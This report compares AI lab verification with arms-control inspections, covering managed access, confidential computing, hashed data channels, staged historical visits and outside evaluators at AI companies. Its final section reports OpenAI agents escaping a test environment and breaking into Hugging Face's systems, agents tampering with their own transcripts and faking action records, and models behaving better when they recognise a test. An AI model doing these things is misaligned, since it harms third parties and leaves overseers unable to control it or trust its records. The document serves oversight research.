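The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another. The rules, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, are meant to protect both sides. The inspection team includes nobody from either country, and it negotiates with the host over which places it will enter. The host may remove papers, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present. It may also ask the team to inspect only a certain number of buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones, as in the delegation's lottery.

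In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that any place or object it withholds has nothing to do with the suspected breach. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look in from the doorway. This rule suits an AI company well. If the company won't let the engineer read the minutes of the release meeting, it should have to propose another way to show who approved the model and when.

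Other parts of the chemical weapons inspection system would transfer badly to AI. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country and may then take up to 108 hours to let them in. At a chemical plant, inspectors can watch the gates for departing lorries during the delay, and chemicals leave traces in soil and drains. An AI developer could delete its records in minutes and send a model out over a network. An employee could also carry the model out on a drive, since the convention exempts staff and their own cars from searches. Logging off the computers is a modest precaution at a chemical plant, but at an AI company it would remove nearly everything worth inspecting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests giving human inspectors the narrower task of picking racks at random and checking whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring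 equipment.

#### Neutral intermediaries

A third party could see everything and report only whether the host is keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman write that this removes the trade-off in principle. In practice, the visitor may doubt that the third party would report a breach, and the host may fear that spies have infiltrated it.

Iraq had reason to fear that inspections would be used for spying. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a 1999 *Washington Post* report that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that sent pictures from the UN inspectors' cameras to their Baghdad headquarters. The newspaper said the antennas were there to intercept Iraqi military communications and that the inspectors didn't know about them. The US government refused to comment directly. A UN panel then recommended that inspectors be UN employees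 wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments. An AI inspectorate would find that advice hard to follow, since most people who understand frontier training have worked for one of the companies it would inspect.

The intermediary could also be a data centre that both sides trust. In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, the host would rerun a small section of its training record there to show that it produces the expected weights. Staff would have limited contact with the outside, and very little information could leave. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea as moderately feasible within one to six years, but caution that it may be impossible to know whether a different record could have produced the same weights.

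#### Confidential computing

With confidential computing, the two sides can agree on a program, read every line of it and run it on data that only the host can see. The visitor sees only the program's output. Harack points out that human inspectors can't offer the same guarantee, because they notice and remember things unrelated to their task. A company that won't show a visitor its training data might still run a program that searches the data for nerve-agent recipes and prints yes or no.

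The visitor also has to keep her test questions secret, because they may contain dangerous knowledge and a company that saw them in advance could train its model to pass. Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have run a demonstration in which each side kept its own data private. He thinks companies and safety institutes could use the approach at scale now, though it may not yet protect state secrets from a great power.

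Even if the chips were unbreakable, the host could run the agreed program on a clean copy of the data instead of the real data. To guard against this, the host can hand over a hash of the data beforehand, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal what is in it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which a company records hashes at many points during training. A customer later recomputes chosen stretches of the training inside a protected part of a chip and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. Because the company makes the hashes itself, they can show that it hasn't altered its records since, but not that it recorded everything it did.

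#### Data channels that both sides can inspect

A visitor who wants a complete record has to monitor the data centre's cables, much as chemical inspectors monitor a plant's gates. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device at the edge of a data centre that hashes everything going in and out. The visitor receives only the hashes, sent along an optical fibre with a passive splitter, which divides the light without processing it. The splitter gives the host a copy of every bit sent to the visitor, so the host can confirm that no secrets are leaking. Neither side has to trust a chip that the other made.

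Later the visitor picks some hashes at random. The host must produce the matching data in a secure facility, where a computer checks it without showing it to the visitor. If the host has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record, however much traffic there is.

The device must also stop the host from smuggling out results in ways a hash wouldn't reveal, such as tiny variations in packet timing or in unused parts of the packets' labels. It re-times the packets and overwrites those parts with random numbers that both sides help to generate. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Their design assumes somebody is guarding the building, and it stops the results of secret work from leaving through the cables but doesn't stop the work itself. Baker and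 colleagues sketch taps between the servers inside, which would be closer to the work. They think such taps might also confirm that agreed data filled most of a cluster's memory at a given moment, leaving little room for an undeclared model.

Older treaties used the same principle with simpler equipment. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries photographed one another's territory from aircraft whose sensors had an agreed resolution. The country being photographed could inspect the aircraft before it took off, or insist on supplying its own aircraft instead.

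#### Which of these are verification

The four approaches meet the strict test of verification to different degrees.

| Approach | What the visitor learns | What could still go wrong for the host | Supervised access or verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | What inspectors see in the places they enter, with unrelated items covered | Inspectors remember or record too much | Supervised access, with some verification where inspectors choose the buildings and take samples |
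| Neutral intermediary | The intermediary's verdict | Spies use the intermediary | Depends on the intermediary's own access: a neutral person on an escorted tour is still on an escorted tour |
| Confidential computing | The answer to one agreed question about hidden data | Someone breaks the chip's protection | Verification of narrow claims between companies, if hashes fix the data beforehand; not yet dependable between great powers |
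| Shared data channel | Hashes of all the traffic, and the results of random checks | Someone gets past the guards with a recording device | Verification of one declared site, once somebody has built the system and the facility that checks the data |

None of the four would find a data centre that the host had not declared.

A delegation that leaves next month can't install a fibre splitter, but it can ask for two of the chemical inspectors' rules. Under these rules, the visitors choose which permitted items they see, and the host offers some other proof of anything it withholds.

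## What escorted visits revealed and missed in the past

Past visits suggest how much those two rules matter. For each of the five cases below, it helps to know who chose the site, how long the host had to prepare, what the visitors saw and concluded, and what others learned later.

### Theresienstadt, 1944

Theresienstadt was a fortress town in German-occupied Bohemia where the Nazis confined Jews, many of whom they later sent to Auschwitz. In September 1942, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked to visit the town to check that its parcels were reaching the prisoners, and German officials refused. Daniel Palmieri, a historian at the ICRC, describes 22 months of negotiation, during which the Germans postponed the visit five times.

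The German authorities gave permission for a visit to the Theresienstadt ghetto on 19 June 1944, and Maurice Rossel, a Swiss doctor who had joined the ICRC that February, arrived four days later. The Germans had already spent months on what they called the beautification of the ghetto, which included deporting 7,500 people to Auschwitz in May, according to Fracapane, who has studied the Danish prisoners. They also moved some of the Danes into better housing, coached them for the visit and threatened to deport anyone who revealed the real conditions. According to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, the organisers checked the whole route several times and ordered disabled prisoners to stay off the streets. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum says they aimed to cover up the mass murder of Europe's Jews.

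Nazi officials accompanied Rossel and two Danish delegates throughout. The only inhabitant Rossel could talk to was Paul Eppstein, the "Jewish elder", who gave a welcome speech. Commanders of prisoner-of-war camps also knew in advance when the ICRC was coming and could tidy up, so its delegates normally insisted on private interviews with prisoners. Rossel had no such interviews. He still wrote his report in the format he had learned for prisoner-of-war camps, with headings for housing, food and medical care, and described the conditions as acceptable.

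Whether Rossel believed this is still disputed. Claude Lanzmann, who interviewed him in 1979 for the documentary *Shoah*, thought the Germans had duped him, and Rossel refused to retract anything. Palmieri thinks Rossel saw through the performance. Rossel knew from other camps that conditions in Germany had worsened that year, yet the people he met at Theresienstadt were well fed, and some of their food was unobtainable even in Prague. He expressed astonishment several times in the report and remarked sarcastically to his escorts that he couldn't see why the visit had been so hard to arrange when everything was in such good order.

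Palmieri relies mostly on tone as evidence, and he works for the organisation that sent Rossel, so his reading deserves some caution. But whether Rossel was fooled matters less than it seems, because his readers received the same report either way. The private interviews were the check most likely to expose the staging, and he went ahead without them and still gave a verdict.

The ICRC had been more careful about whom it sent. The German Red Cross had asked for Carl-Jakob Burckhardt, one of the ICRC's most respected members, and he declined. Palmieri believes that the ICRC expected a propaganda exercise and settled on a junior delegate because his approval would be less useful to the Germans. It also feared that it would lose access to other camps if it sent no one. Anyone sending a delegation to an AI company faces a similar choice, since a famous scientist's presence makes a tour more useful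 to the host but no more informative.

### Soviet biological laboratories, 1991

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet government then built the largest biological weapons programme in the world, partly inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical agency. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they had no firm evidence until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

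In May 1990, Britain and the United States protested privately to the Soviet Union about its biological weapons programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes internal papers in which Soviet officials discuss how to respond. They decided to go on concealing the programme. The Politburo member responsible for military industry sent even the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a highly selective account of it. A visitor may therefore be right that a head of government or chief executive is sincere and still be wrong about the organisation.

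After long negotiations, a joint British and American team visited four institutes in January 1991. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's second-in-command, escorted the visitors and fled to the United States the following year. He has described the trip in detail, as has Christopher Davis of British defence intelligence, who was on the visiting team and gave an American television interview, Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*. Alibek's reputation depended on his dramatic story, but the two men agree on some of the strangest details.

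Accounts of the visits differ on who chose the sites. Davis recalls four places that his side was worried about. Alibek and Handelman (1999) write in *Biohazard* that the Soviet foreign ministry left the choice to Biopreparat, which picked four of its roughly 40 facilities, while the defence ministry refused to open any of its own. Both versions may be partly true. Alibek's colleagues included Pasechnik's old institute because they expected the visitors to demand it, and because they had already removed the evidence there.

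#### How the hosts used up the time

The visitors had two days at each institute, and the hosts planned to waste as much of that time as possible. They told a bus driver not to hurry. Directors gave long speeches and lavish lunches, and stocked vodka and cognac in the hope of getting the visitors drunk. By the second institute, at Obolensk, the visitors had stopped accepting refreshments.

The director at Obolensk then told the visitors that they could go anywhere, but that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend two weeks in quarantine. Alibek had ordered staff to disinfect the whole site that weekend, so the visitors could safely have walked through any room without protective clothing. A host can cite safety as well as secrecy to keep visitors out, and a safety rule is harder to dispute.

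The visitors asked for a complete tour anyway, and Davis produced a map and pointed to a building that contained the site's newest and largest explosive test chamber. Alibek assumed that the map came from satellite photographs, since Pasechnik couldn't have known about the building. In the first building Davis's group toured, they reached a dark chamber, and the escorts said that the bulb or the switch was broken. When Davis took out a torch, a Soviet scientist grabbed it and would not let go. After the two sides agreed that torches were allowed, Davis saw that a steel door was heavily dented, as if by explosions. The staff told him that workmen had hammered it to make it fit.

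Alibek tells the same story, including the hammer. He adds that the scientist forgot his prepared answer, which was to admit to the explosions and say that the institute was studying how to protect soldiers from germ weapons. The visitors learned more from his mistake than they would have from that answer.

#### What the visitors could not see

At Vector, an institute in Siberia, the hosts kept their guests on the ground floor of a building where scientists worked upstairs on smallpox, Ebola and Marburg viruses. The visitors asked to take air samples and smears. Alibek replied that he had no instructions about letting samples leave the country, and that they were welcome to wait while he asked. They gave up. Alibek and Vector's director were relieved, because they had feared for months that the team would bring equipment to detect viral DNA and would find the smallpox.

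The smallpox came up in conversation instead. Frank Malinoski, an American scientist on the team, says in Frontline's *Frank Malinoski* that people at Vector told the team that they were working with the virus, which an international agreement restricted to two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow. Davis remembers staff who talked about cloning smallpox DNA and then denied having any smallpox. His escorts stopped the tour and kept his group in a room for an hour or more while they made telephone calls.

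Malinoski also saw an empty cold room, two storeys high and about 40 feet square, and nobody would say what it had held. At institutes with thousands of employees, he saw only ten to thirty people. Some of them boasted in the corridors, away from the tape recorders, that the Americans didn't know how virulent plague could be.

Davis told Alibek over dinner that he and his colleagues did not believe a word. According to Hoffman, they went home more suspicious than they had arrived. Biopreparat reported to its superiors that the visitors could prove nothing. The visitors were right to be suspicious, and Biopreparat was right that they had no proof. Large fermenters and aerosol chambers can serve defensive research, as the hosts kept saying. The visitors could reject that explanation mostly because Pasechnik, a defector, had already told them what the equipment was for, and also because the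 American defensive programme needed only two buildings.

#### What happened afterwards

The Soviet side demanded visits in return, and in December 1991 a Soviet team toured American sites. Alibek was with them at Fort Detrick, the main American biodefence centre, on 11 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Davis says that the hosts answered every question they could and gave details of the old programme that few Americans had heard, and that the visitors saw rusting machinery at a former weapons plant in Arkansas. He thinks this convinced some of the delegation, but he believes others went home and persuaded the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, that the Americans could restart production within months. Even a benign host that opens almost everything may fail to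 reassure a government that listens to its most suspicious advisers.

Malinoski doubts that his Soviet guides ever believed in an American programme, and thinks they asked for return visits to gain time. If so, they succeeded, because the team came back while Washington was preoccupied with the war in Iraq and, according to Malinoski, nobody pressed the advantage.

Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. That September, Russia agreed to let British and American teams visit its non-military biological sites at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The three governments also agreed to discuss visits to military sites. A minister later told the UK Parliament that the teams visited four Russian facilities, in October 1993 and January 1994. In 2016 the military institutes were still closed to outsiders,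 according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. He writes that under Vladimir Putin senior officials again claim that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

Negotiators tried to give the convention an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the Americans worried about secrets and also argued that the measures would not verify compliance and would give violators political cover. The 1991 visits only partly support the worry about cover. Biopreparat considered them a success, but the visitors were specialists with good intelligence and were not deceived, though less prepared visitors might have been. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the convention will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons,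 but is unlikely to get them soon.

### Kumchang-ri, 1999

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant in caverns at Kumchang-ri, about 50 miles from its known nuclear centre at Yongbyon. At a meeting in December, the North Koreans said that the caverns were for storing food and that a look inside would cost $300 million, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. The Americans had chosen the site, but North Korea had plenty of warning, because the two sides agreed on the visit in March 1999 and the team didn't arrive until May. North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about as much as the fee it had demanded, although the Arms Control Association reports that Washington described its food aid as strictly humanitarian.

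The agreement let the 14 visitors work "in the manner the US deemed necessary". According to the State Department's account, in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the local official in charge gave the team a tour, and the team then spent two days walking every tunnel several times, measuring and filming at its own pace. Almost all of the tunnels were bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment or tried to hide part of the site. The US government concluded that the caverns contained no reactor or plutonium plant and were badly shaped for either, though North Korea could adapt them with substantial changes, according to the Federation of American Scientists page *Kumchangni*. A second team found the site unchanged a year later (Washington File, *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*, 2000).

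A commentary from the Nautilus Institute raised the possibility that North Korea had cleared the site before the visit. This is less likely with bare rock tunnels than with a finished building, because the hosts would have had to remove wiring, floors and fittings without leaving marks. A better objection is that the team may have come too early. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reports that a State Department spokesman said construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would expect to find nuclear equipment. The visit therefore showed what was in the tunnels but not what their builders had intended.

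Finding Kumchang-ri empty revealed even less about the rest of the country. Suppose an analyst had been 60% sure that North Korea was hiding one nuclear site somewhere, and thought there was a 40% chance that such a site would be Kumchang-ri. Finding it empty should have lowered her suspicion from 60% to 47%. If she had put the chance that it was Kumchang-ri at only 10%, her suspicion should have fallen to 57%.

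North Korea was probably working on a different route to a bomb at the time. The Americans worried that Kumchang-ri might be a source of plutonium. The American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker later concluded that North Korea had also been trying to enrich uranium, and had sped up that effort through its dealings with the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan in the 1990s. The team at Kumchang-ri had not been looking for uranium enrichment, and its government was careful to report only on the site.

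### Yongbyon, 2004 and 2010

North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and announced that it was turning spent reactor fuel into plutonium for weapons. It later invited an unofficial delegation to Yongbyon that included Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, Hecker (2004) suggests that the hosts invited the delegation because they feared that Washington did not believe them. The visitors therefore had to guard against exaggeration more than concealment. The hosts also worried about being too convincing, and a vice minister asked whether the United States would use Hecker's conclusions as a pretext to attack.

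Some claims were easy to confirm. Steam rose from the reactor's cooling tower in the morning and afternoon, and the control room instruments suggested that the reactor was running normally. To check that 8,000 spent fuel rods had left their storage pool, Hecker looked down and saw open canisters and gaps where others had been. When he pointed out that some canisters were still closed, the hosts let him pick one at random and opened it under water, and it was empty.

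One canister is a small sample, but the hosts had no time to prepare for his choice. He also asked to see the building where the rods would have entered the reprocessing plant, but his guides told him that nobody was working there that day.

The hosts then brought a box to a conference room and showed him a glass jar that they said contained 200 grams of plutonium metal. Hecker held it in a gloved hand. It was fairly heavy and slightly warm in a freezing building, and a radiation detector responded to the box. All this was consistent with plutonium, but he would not confirm that it was plutonium without a few simple tests that he had no means of doing. Showing whether the metal came from the recent batch would have taken a more sophisticated measurement. He told his hosts that they could probably make plutonium metal, but that he had seen nothing to show they could build a bomb with it or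 put one on a missile. When he asked to meet people who could discuss this, they said there was not enough time.

On the same trip, the vice minister said that North Korea had no equipment, facilities or scientists for enriching uranium. Hecker reported that he could not substantiate this. He heard the same denial on five more trips.

#### The centrifuges

On Hecker's seventh trip to North Korea, in November 2010, officials took him to a building at Yongbyon. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes him looking down through a window at a modern hall full of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. An engineer told him there were 2,000. Hecker had visited the same building in February 2008, when it was a fuel workshop, and had correctly confirmed that the North Koreans had disabled it, but less than three years later it held the centrifuges.

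The engineer admitted that he and his colleagues hadn't wanted to show the plant but their superiors had ordered them to. The guides hurried the visitors through and volunteered nothing. The visitors still learned the plant's capacity by asking persistently, and Hecker considered this the most important detail. He used it to calculate that the plant could make up to two tonnes of reactor fuel a year or, if its machines were rearranged, up to 40 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium.

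Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running. His hosts said that they had started building in April 2009 and finished a few days before he arrived. The speed surprised him, since Iran had taken about 20 years to reach a similar scale. It would be easier to explain if the engineers had practised somewhere else. Hecker worried most that a second plant might be making bomb-grade material at an unknown site. He observed that outsiders had failed to detect this plant even though it was in the middle of North Korea's most closely watched nuclear complex.

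A North Korean official reminded Hecker that nobody had believed the country's 2009 announcement that it would enrich uranium, "including you, Dr. Hecker". In a talk after the trip, *Return trip to North Korea* (Hecker, 2010), he summed up his experience on a slide: "They had a specific message for each visit". In 2004 the message was about plutonium, and the hosts were candid about it while denying everything else. Candour about one subject is weak evidence of honesty about another, particularly when the host gains from being believed about the first. An AI company that wants investors or rivals to take its newest model seriously may show frankly what the model can do, but be much less frank about how the company trained it.

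### Nuclear laboratories after the Cold War

American and Russian weapons scientists had longer to get to know one another. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories exchanged visits. Hecker, who was still running Los Alamos, went to Arzamas-16, a closed city where Soviet scientists had designed their first atomic bomb. The hosts chose what to show, and both governments approved the visitors and the topics. From 1993 the laboratories ran experiments together. From 1994 American specialists also helped Russian colleagues install fences, detectors and accounting systems to protect plutonium and enriched uranium. Russia ended most of that security work in 2014.

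Visitors who return over several years can learn things that a two-day tour would miss, such as whether guards use new equipment after it is installed and whether an engineer gives the same answer two years later. The Americans learned that Russian institutes had relied more on guards and closed cities than on measuring how much nuclear material they held. This was embarrassing to admit, but the Russians had a reason to do so because they wanted help. The exchanges are a poor test of whether visits catch liars, since the Americans were seldom trying to disprove a Russian denial.

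Openness in one place did not spread to others. The Russian government kept its military biological institutes closed in the same years that its nuclear scientists were receiving visitors. A visitor who judged Russia by its nuclear scientists would have been misled about its microbiologists, and a visitor to a technology company could make the same mistake by judging one division by another.

A visitor's long-standing contacts can also provide a second opinion. Hecker had known Chinese nuclear weapons scientists since 1994. On his way home from Yongbyon in 2004, he stopped in Beijing and learned what they thought of the North Korean programme, and he discussed it with them again after each later trip, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *2004*.

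### Recognising a staged visit

Cleared rooms, scripted staff and sudden changes of plan appear in these cases, but also in cases where the host was not hiding what the visitors suspected.

| What the visitors noticed | Where the host was hiding something | Where there was another reason |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or spotless rooms | Soviet staff had removed equipment and disinfected laboratories | At Kumchang-ri, builders had not finished the tunnels |
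| Conditions much better than in the surrounding area | Food at Theresienstadt that people could not buy in Prague | The gleaming centrifuge hall at Yongbyon was real |
| Few staff, who say little | One permitted speaker at Theresienstadt; 10 to 30 people out of thousands at Soviet institutes | At Yongbyon in 2010, reluctant engineers were obeying an order to show the plant |
| Delays and changes of plan | Five postponements at Theresienstadt; the hour-long halt at Vector | Bargaining over the price at Kumchang-ri; an unplanned night in Sverdlovsk |
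| Odd behaviour by an escort | The struggle over the torch at Obolensk | Alibek's old brown sweater |

On the way to Siberia, the team's chartered plane landed in Sverdlovsk, the city of the anthrax outbreak, and the team spent the night there. The visitors thought their hosts had arranged the stop, but Alibek says bad weather forced it. The visitors also worried that his sweater concealed secret equipment, though he wore it as a private protest against official dress. The Soviet scientist who grabbed the torch may have made a similar mistake, since Davis thinks his hosts took it for an advanced sampling device. People who expect deception see it in ordinary things, and if a delegation reports every oddity, the few that matter will be hard to pick out.

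The most useful sign in these cases is how the host responds when a visitor expresses doubt. Broken bulbs and locked doors are weak evidence on their own because they are common even where nothing is being hidden, but an honest host can usually find a lamp. When Hecker had doubts about the closed canisters at Yongbyon, his guides opened one of his choice. When Davis had doubts about the dark chamber at Obolensk, a scientist tried to take away his light. If the Soviet hosts had been doing only defensive research, they would have had good reason to let him look, so the struggle was strong evidence against them.

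This test also has limits, because a host may willingly resolve doubts about a claim it wants visitors to believe. The North Koreans' response to Hecker's doubts about plutonium gave him no reason to trust what they told him about uranium.

#### Noticing and reporting

The visitors to the Soviet laboratories knew that their hosts were lying, and Rossel may have known too. How they reported partly determined what they could do with that knowledge. Rossel filled in a form on housing, food and medical care, which had no natural place to record that his hosts had let him speak to only one person. Davis found that diplomatic manners allowed him to call an explanation difficult to believe, but not rubbish.

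Hecker's testimony in 2004 is a better model. For each building, he put what his hosts had told him in italics and what he had observed in ordinary type, and he listed the rooms he had not seen. He distinguished evidence that was "consistent with" a claim from evidence that "confirmed" it. Before he left, he told the North Korean officials what he would say. They had hoped for firmer conclusions but asked him to report it in those words. A senator who read the testimony could see which parts relied on North Korean statements, and nobody could fairly have quoted it as proof that the country had no uranium programme.

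### The deceptions nobody knows about

These five cases are a biased sample because they are famous. People know how the Germans staged Theresienstadt because Germany lost the war and some prisoners survived. They know how the Soviets hid their laboratories because senior scientists defected and the state collapsed. Outsiders learned about the centrifuges at Yongbyon because North Korea decided to show them. A host that staged a convincing tour, kept its staff loyal and stayed in power would not be among the known cases. Malinoski thinks the Soviets tried fanciful stories in 1991 partly because Western governments had already accepted one about the outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

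Deceptions that were never discovered are missing from the historical record, which makes a visit without warning signs look more reassuring than it should. Suppose half of all deceivers are clumsy and leave an obvious sign on 90% of visits, while the other half are careful and leave one on 10%, and historians only find out about the clumsy ones. An engineer who relied on the historical record would expect a deceiver to leave a sign 90% of the time. If honest hosts produce an apparent sign on 20% of visits, she would conclude that a visit without one lowers a 50% suspicion of deception to 11%. But deceivers as a whole leave signs on only half of visits, so her suspicion should fall only to 38%.

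The record is also biased in the other direction. Few people write books about the many tours on which honest hosts lost a key or ran late, so the figure of 20% is a guess, and the true figure could be much higher. A sign that also appears on half of honest visits is weak evidence, however sinister it looks in a memoir. Organisations that send many delegations could reduce the uncertainty by having them record every locked room, missing person and change of schedule, including on visits to hosts whom nobody suspects.

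## The terms on which outside evaluators now work inside AI companies

The visitors to the Soviet laboratories had two days at each institute. Some outside evaluators now spend weeks or months inside AI companies, working on company computers and reading internal records, and they know the subject well. But the companies still decide which records they read and whom they meet.

Evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, lists three weaknesses of that approach in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do serious damage before release, while the company is using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use. And a model may recognise a test and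 behave better than it otherwise would.

### Testing a rival's models from outside

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, each company gave the other API access to versions of its models with fewer safeguards than usual. The tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

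Each company wrote its own questions, so the host couldn't rehearse the answers. Anthropic used long simulated conversations about high-stakes situations and said that no single team could think of every useful scenario, as VentureBeat reported. A rival also has a motive to find faults, but each company knew the other was about to publish results on its models, which gave both a reason to be gentle. At least one published result was unflattering to Anthropic, because OpenAI's o3 came out as better aligned than a Claude model. Publishing it is a small point in Anthropic's favour, though anyone could have run similar tests on the public versions.

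A hostile developer could have hidden almost everything except how the chosen models answered. The testers did not see how the other company trained its models, what it used them for internally or what it had not released. A developer could also have passed the questions to a better-behaved model, since FlashProve did not exist yet. Either company could end the exercise by cutting off the other's access, and Anthropic later cut off the access of a different team at OpenAI.

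### METR's reviews and its placement at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, began by reviewing documents. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its own models would commit sabotage. The evidence METR (2025) lists includes capability tests, an alignment audit, the behaviour of models already in use and information about safeguards. Anthropic had assembled this evidence to support its own conclusion, and a hostile developer in its position could have left out whatever didn't fit.

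Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope, and tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. Hecker similarly used italics for what his North Korean hosts had told him. Readers who can't see the redacted passages at least get an assessment from someone who has read them, but METR couldn't judge evidence that Anthropic had not included in the report.

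METR (2026) also published an unfavourable verdict, finding that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automating AI research. METR thought that a survey of how people used the model was little help in judging the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

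Anthropic gave up some control by letting METR publish criticism of its reasoning, but perhaps not much, because the criticism did not expose a secret. If 90% of benign companies and 60% of hostile ones would tolerate such a review, then learning that a company did so would lower a 50% estimate that it is hostile to 40%.

Early in 2026 METR sent a staff member to work inside Anthropic for three weeks. According to METR's list of its publications, the task was to attack a subset of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). METR gave the resulting 26-page report to Anthropic and showed a redacted version to some METR staff (METR, 2026). Most of METR therefore had to rely on one colleague's judgement, and the public saw only a summary.

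A hostile developer could have kept any incriminating system out of the subset. It would also have had good reason to agree to the exercise, since it needs to control its agents as much as a benign developer does. Anthropic's permission to test the monitoring is therefore weak evidence of its intentions, although the results are useful evidence of how well the monitoring works.

### Two inquiries at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

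In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The extra days are a mildly good sign. But a company that dislikes the direction of an inquiry can stop inviting the evaluators back, which gives them a strong reason not to annoy it.

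The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

Using AI readers was probably still the right choice. Suppose ten of a million transcripts are incriminating, and three people can each read 100 a day. In six days they would read 1,800 and have about a 2% chance of seeing any of the ten. AI readers that went through all million would have a 97% chance of catching at least one, even if they recognised each incriminating transcript only 30% of the time. If they also flagged one innocent transcript in a thousand, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, which three people could check in the same six days.

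The 97% figure depends on the AI readers' mistakes being independent. If all ten agents covered their tracks in the same way, a reader that missed one would probably miss them all, and the chance could fall to 30%. This is a realistic worry because METR (2026) describes agents that researched how to tamper with their own transcripts and found a way to fake records of their actions. So a company can honestly hand over files that mislead the evaluators because its own AI has altered them. A hostile company can simply leave transcripts out.

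OpenAI agreed at the start that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The company could redact any other non-public information, but the investigators stated at the top of the report whether they thought anything important was missing.

A second exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, had stricter terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers saw internal code and documentation and had access to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

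That last term would suit a hostile developer, which could remove the worst finding without readers knowing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time. The findings also went out of date quickly. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system while the researchers tested the version of 21 July. It later told them it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but they had not checked this.

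### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others and has since begun working with them. He also wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to remove them when they became inconvenient.

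Amodei thinks a voluntary offer can spread through recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", which fits Amodei's account. But the promise came after details of the Hugging Face break-in had emerged, when OpenAI had other reasons to look open.

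"Employee-like" access can vary widely by job. An engineer may be able to search most of a company's code and read years of internal messages, while a salesperson can see little of either. In October METR suggested a more exact standard for experiments on unreleased models, namely access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

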